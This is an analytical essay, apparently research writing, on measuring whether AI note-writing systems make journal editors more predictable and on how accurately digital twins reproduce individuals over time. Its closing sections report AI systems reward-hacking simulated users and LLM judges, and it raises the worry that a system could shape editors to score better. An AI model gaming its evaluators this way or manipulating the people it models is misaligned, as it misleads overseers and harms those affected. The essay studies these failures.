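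The result is the rise in average log score among editors who got notes minus the rise among those who didn't. The new copies are necessary because a forecaster trained on the old decisions could do badly on an editor who had changed, even if she had become more regular. The forecaster also has to read the papers, or it would miss a change like the switch from checking proofs to counting experiments.

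The periods compared should also be equally long. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) describes earlier research in which shoppers were less predictable over short periods than over long ones.

The study need not be very large. If notes raised every editor's acceptance rate from 60% to 65%, the best average score would improve by about 0.026. With 100 scored decisions per editor before and after, about 25 editors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this. Real editors would vary in their responses, so the study would need more than 25 per group.

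This design would show whether notes make editors more predictable, but not whether a system learns to write notes that have this effect. One commenter made a similar objection to zdgroff's proposal. To answer it, the journals could add a third group of editors. Their notes would come from a system trained to improve its prediction score, while the second group's notes would come from a system trained only to be helpful. If the third group became more predictable than the second, this would be good evidence for the incentive Russell described.

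The hardest part of the study might be keeping the comparison group away from AI. If some of those editors used it anyway, as some reviewers did in the ICML trial, the study would underestimate the effect.

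## How well a model reproduces one person, and for how long

AI can't change a model of the editor that the journal made beforehand, however much it changes the editor herself. Whether the journal can score a system against that model depends on how closely the model matched her at first and how quickly she diverges from it.

### Building a model of one person

Most such models, which researchers often call digital twins, are ordinary large language models with a file about one person in the prompt. The file can come from several sources:

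- **An interview.** Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Each transcript, about 6,500 words long on average, went into a prompt that told the model to imitate the person.
- **A survey.** Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and so on. They gave the model most of each person's answers as text and held back the rest for testing.
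- **Existing records.** Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used a German panel survey with more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. Giving the model the raw answers worked better than giving it a written summary.
- **An activity log.** Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their 20 phone users. The model reasons about what the person is doing, looks up its own earlier notes on similar moments, and predicts the next eight actions.

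The editor's file could contain her past decisions, her letters to authors and an interview about how she judges papers.

### Her own consistency as the yardstick

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often ask them the same questions again about two weeks later. They then divide the model's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the normalized accuracy is 68/80 = 85%.

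The model in the example gets 32% of the answers wrong, not 15%, as a reader might assume from its normalized accuracy. If always giving the most popular answer would match 60% of the person's answers, a program that did so would have a normalized accuracy of 75% without knowing anything about the person.

A model can match a person's decisions more often than she matches her own. Suppose the editor decides on the same borderline paper twice, with a 60% chance of accepting it each time. Her two decisions will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always predicts acceptance will match 60% of her decisions, so its normalized accuracy (its match rate divided by hers) is 115%. But it would be a terrible snapshot of her, because a system scored against it would learn to forecast acceptance with certainty. That system's log score on her real decisions would be minus infinity as soon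 as she rejected a paper.

### What the tests have found

The best-known result is a score of 85% for reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, which Park and colleagues first reported in 2024. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a score of about 70% for models given only people's demographics.

In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 matches 72.8% of people's responses when given both their interviews and their survey answers. People matched 79.5% of their own responses when asked again, so the model's normalized accuracy is about 92%. Always choosing the most common answer would give a normalized accuracy of 75%. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better than Opus, matching 75.2% of responses before normalization.

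Much of this accuracy comes from inference. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. But the extra information didn't help predict choices in economic games played for real money. In those games, no model that relied on a prompt alone clearly beat predicting the average choice. Models trained on other participants' choices did slightly better, but they predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

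The Twin-2K-500 models reached a normalized accuracy of about 88%. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, so a model that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Under this scoring, random guessing reaches a normalized accuracy of about 72%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same models a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The models' predictions were barely more accurate with a person's answers to 500 questions than with no information about the person, and no more accurate than with 14 demographic facts.

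| Study | What the model had to match | No personal data | Demographics only | Full file | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, exactly | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | Known experiments and a pricing study, with partial credit | 59.2% (random guessing) | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | New studies, with partial credit | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

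The full file did help the models in the new studies rank people. The correlation between the models' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

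Park and colleagues' models seem to have captured individuals much better than the models in the new studies did. Given the full file, Park's models agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal data 64% of the time. In the new studies, the full-file models were closer to the model without personal data than to the people they represented.

Part of the difference may come from Park and colleagues' newer language model, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the results were still modest. The questions probably matter more. Attitudes to politics, religion and family are related to each other and to a life story, while a person's reaction to an unfamiliar experiment may have little to do with anything in the file. The result for economic games fits this explanation, and so do several other findings:

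- Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that models predicted personality answers nearly as well from a few closely related facts as from everything known about the person.
- *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers added.
- *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier model, by Kim and Lee, that filled in people's missing survey answers well but did less well on questions that the survey had never asked.
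- Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their models on other questions from the same German survey, and the best correlation was 0.59.

A model built from hundreds of the editor's decisions could reproduce her judgment fairly well on familiar kinds of paper, even though general-purpose digital twins have done badly on new tasks. It would be least reliable on unfamiliar papers, where the journal needs it most.

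Predicting what people do from moment to moment is harder. Shaikh and colleagues' predictions of phone use were graded from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best model that hadn't been trained on the person. Only 17.1% of the predictions got at least 0.5, which roughly means they had the main actions right. This rose to 26% for the predictions the model was most confident about. The average grade ranged from 0.30 for the least predictable user to 0.46 for the two most predictable. There is no retest to compare these figures with, because a person can't be put in the same moment again.

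### Matching a group without matching anyone in it

Suppose one editor accepts 30% of borderline papers and another, who handles the same number, accepts 90%. A model that swaps the two editors still gets their combined rate of 60% exactly right. But its forecasts would have an average log score (natural log) of −1.38 on their real decisions, far worse than the −0.673 from forecasting 60% for both.

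Real digital twins can fail in a similar way. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used them to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about which people differed from the average. A sample of real answers can correct a model whose answers are too high or too low overall, but it can't supply the information about individuals that the model lacks. For the journal, a few real decisions could correct a snapshot that accepted too many papers, but they couldn't fix its judgment of which papers to accept.

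Group averages can also be wrong. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compared three Pew polls with answers from digital twins of survey respondents. The share of twins giving each answer was off by an average of 12 percentage points, and by 16 among Republicans, so the twins' mistakes about individuals can't have cancelled out.

### How quickly people and their models diverge

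Some of the change in people's answers is noise. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions ten days apart moved to the other side of the scale 8.1% of the time. Simulated people built with standard methods did so 14.9–18.1% of the time, although nothing had happened to them in between. A better method reduced this to 7.4%. The journal could avoid the problem by using the snapshot's probabilities instead of a single answer from it.

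Over longer periods, stability depends heavily on the question. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) examined 293 survey questions that the same people were asked three times between 2006 and 2014. It estimated each question's reliability, which is roughly how far differences in people's answers reflect real differences between them. Reliability was above 0.85 for 21% of the questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 24%. Facts about people's background and religion were generally more reliable than opinions. Fifteen questions, mostly about racial discrimination and stereotypes, were below 0.40.

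People may answer the same question differently over time even if their views haven't changed. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 attitudes and behaviours from the same survey to test whether people keep updating their views as they learn new things or have dispositions that settle early in life. The results were complicated but fitted settled dispositions better, which suggests that a model of someone's general attitudes could stay useful for years.

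Behaviour may go out of date faster. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) tested models built from what people did to protect their privacy in 2014. On data from 2023, the overlap between predicted and actual answers was 0.676, against a baseline of 0.780. Models held up well over gaps of four or five years, and those built from attitudes lasted better than those built from behaviour, though they were worse at predicting individuals. The nine-year comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show how fast a model of one person ages. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) also compares groups. A correction fitted to one year's data left errors of 12.0–14.3 percentage points a year later, no better than a simple average from the later year.

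Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on individuals in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built models of Dutch survey members from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The best models exactly matched about 54% of those answers, compared with 48% for a model with no personal data, and they did worst on people with unusual answers. But the test doesn't separate the effect of ageing from the difficulty of predicting answers to new questions. There seems to be no published curve of how a model of one person loses accuracy from month to month.

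A simple calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a model matches 68% of the editor's yes-or-no answers, and she then changes her mind on 10% of the questions, regardless of whether the model had them right. The model keeps most of its correct answers and gains a few by accident:

0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 64.4%

If she changes 25% of her answers, the model's accuracy falls to 59%. A model that started at 95% would have a much larger drop, to 72.5%. At present levels of accuracy, a model's original errors may well matter more than its age.

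The journal also can't bring an old model up to date by telling it what has happened since. When Zhang and Ma gave models of people during the COVID-19 pandemic the date and recent events, accuracy barely changed. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating how people change over the years as an unsolved problem. The journal would have to go back to the editor for new data, and even that could affect her a little. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in a survey once changes people's later answers to at least some of its questions.

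### The accuracy that scoring requires

A system scored against a snapshot copies the snapshot's errors. If the snapshot were a digital twin like those in the 19 new studies, the system would mostly learn to imitate a typical person with the editor's demographics.

The snapshot also needs accurate probabilities, which most of these tests don't measure. Digital twins' answers tend to vary too little. In the new studies, they varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a repeated-choice task, Toubia and colleagues' twins always picked the option most likely to succeed, while only about 30% of people did so every time.

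Suppose a snapshot of the editor errs in the same direction, giving borderline papers a 95% chance of acceptance when she accepts 60% of them. A system that forecasts 95% will then score −0.199 against the snapshot and −1.229 on her decisions, the same as if it had rewritten the snapshot, although nobody has tampered with anything.

*Probable but Not Valid* uses a more suitable test. It scores forecasts of each person's answers with a proper scoring rule and compares the result with the score from forecasting the frequencies of other people's answers. The journal could run a similar test on decisions it held back when building the snapshot. The snapshot would have to score better than −0.673, which the journal could get by forecasting 0.6 for every borderline paper. For a system that only makes forecasts, a snapshot that passes comfortably may be good enough.

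To calculate what the editor would have decided without any notes, the model must also predict her reactions to the notes correctly. Current models are poor at this kind of prediction. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, even the models with a full file typically showed effects about five times as large as people did. Toubia and colleagues' twins missed several well-known effects and reversed one. A journal that relied on such a model could easily blame the notes for changes they didn't cause, or overlook changes they did cause.

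The requirement is strictest when a system searches for notes that the modelled editor will rate highly, because the search favours notes that the model overrates. These errors don't cancel out as they would in a survey, so the model's average error is a poor guide to its error on the notes the editor actually receives.

AI systems have already exploited simulated people and automated judges. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user got higher rewards while becoming worse at its real task. This happened when the simulated user's replies varied little, and making them more varied prevented the decline. *OdysSim* (2026) trained a model to imitate people, with other language models as judges. In roughly 20–25% of cases, the model wrote text aimed at the judge instead of behaving more like a person. Penalizing the model when a detector caught this reduced it to almost zero.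 The model also learned to give short, generic replies because they gave a judge fewer claims to mark as wrong, and the researchers had to change the scoring.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that designers should judge a simulator by its worst errors, not its average accuracy, if another system will optimise against it. Its method searches for the behaviour that exposes the largest errors and collects more real data there. The method worked in simulated control tasks, but the paper leaves language models to later work.

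The equivalent at the journal would be to show the real editor the notes that the modelled editor rates most highly and ask what she thinks of them. But if the model is right, these are also the notes most likely to influence her when she reads them. A colleague could read them instead, although the colleague's opinion would be weaker evidence of what the editor would have thought.
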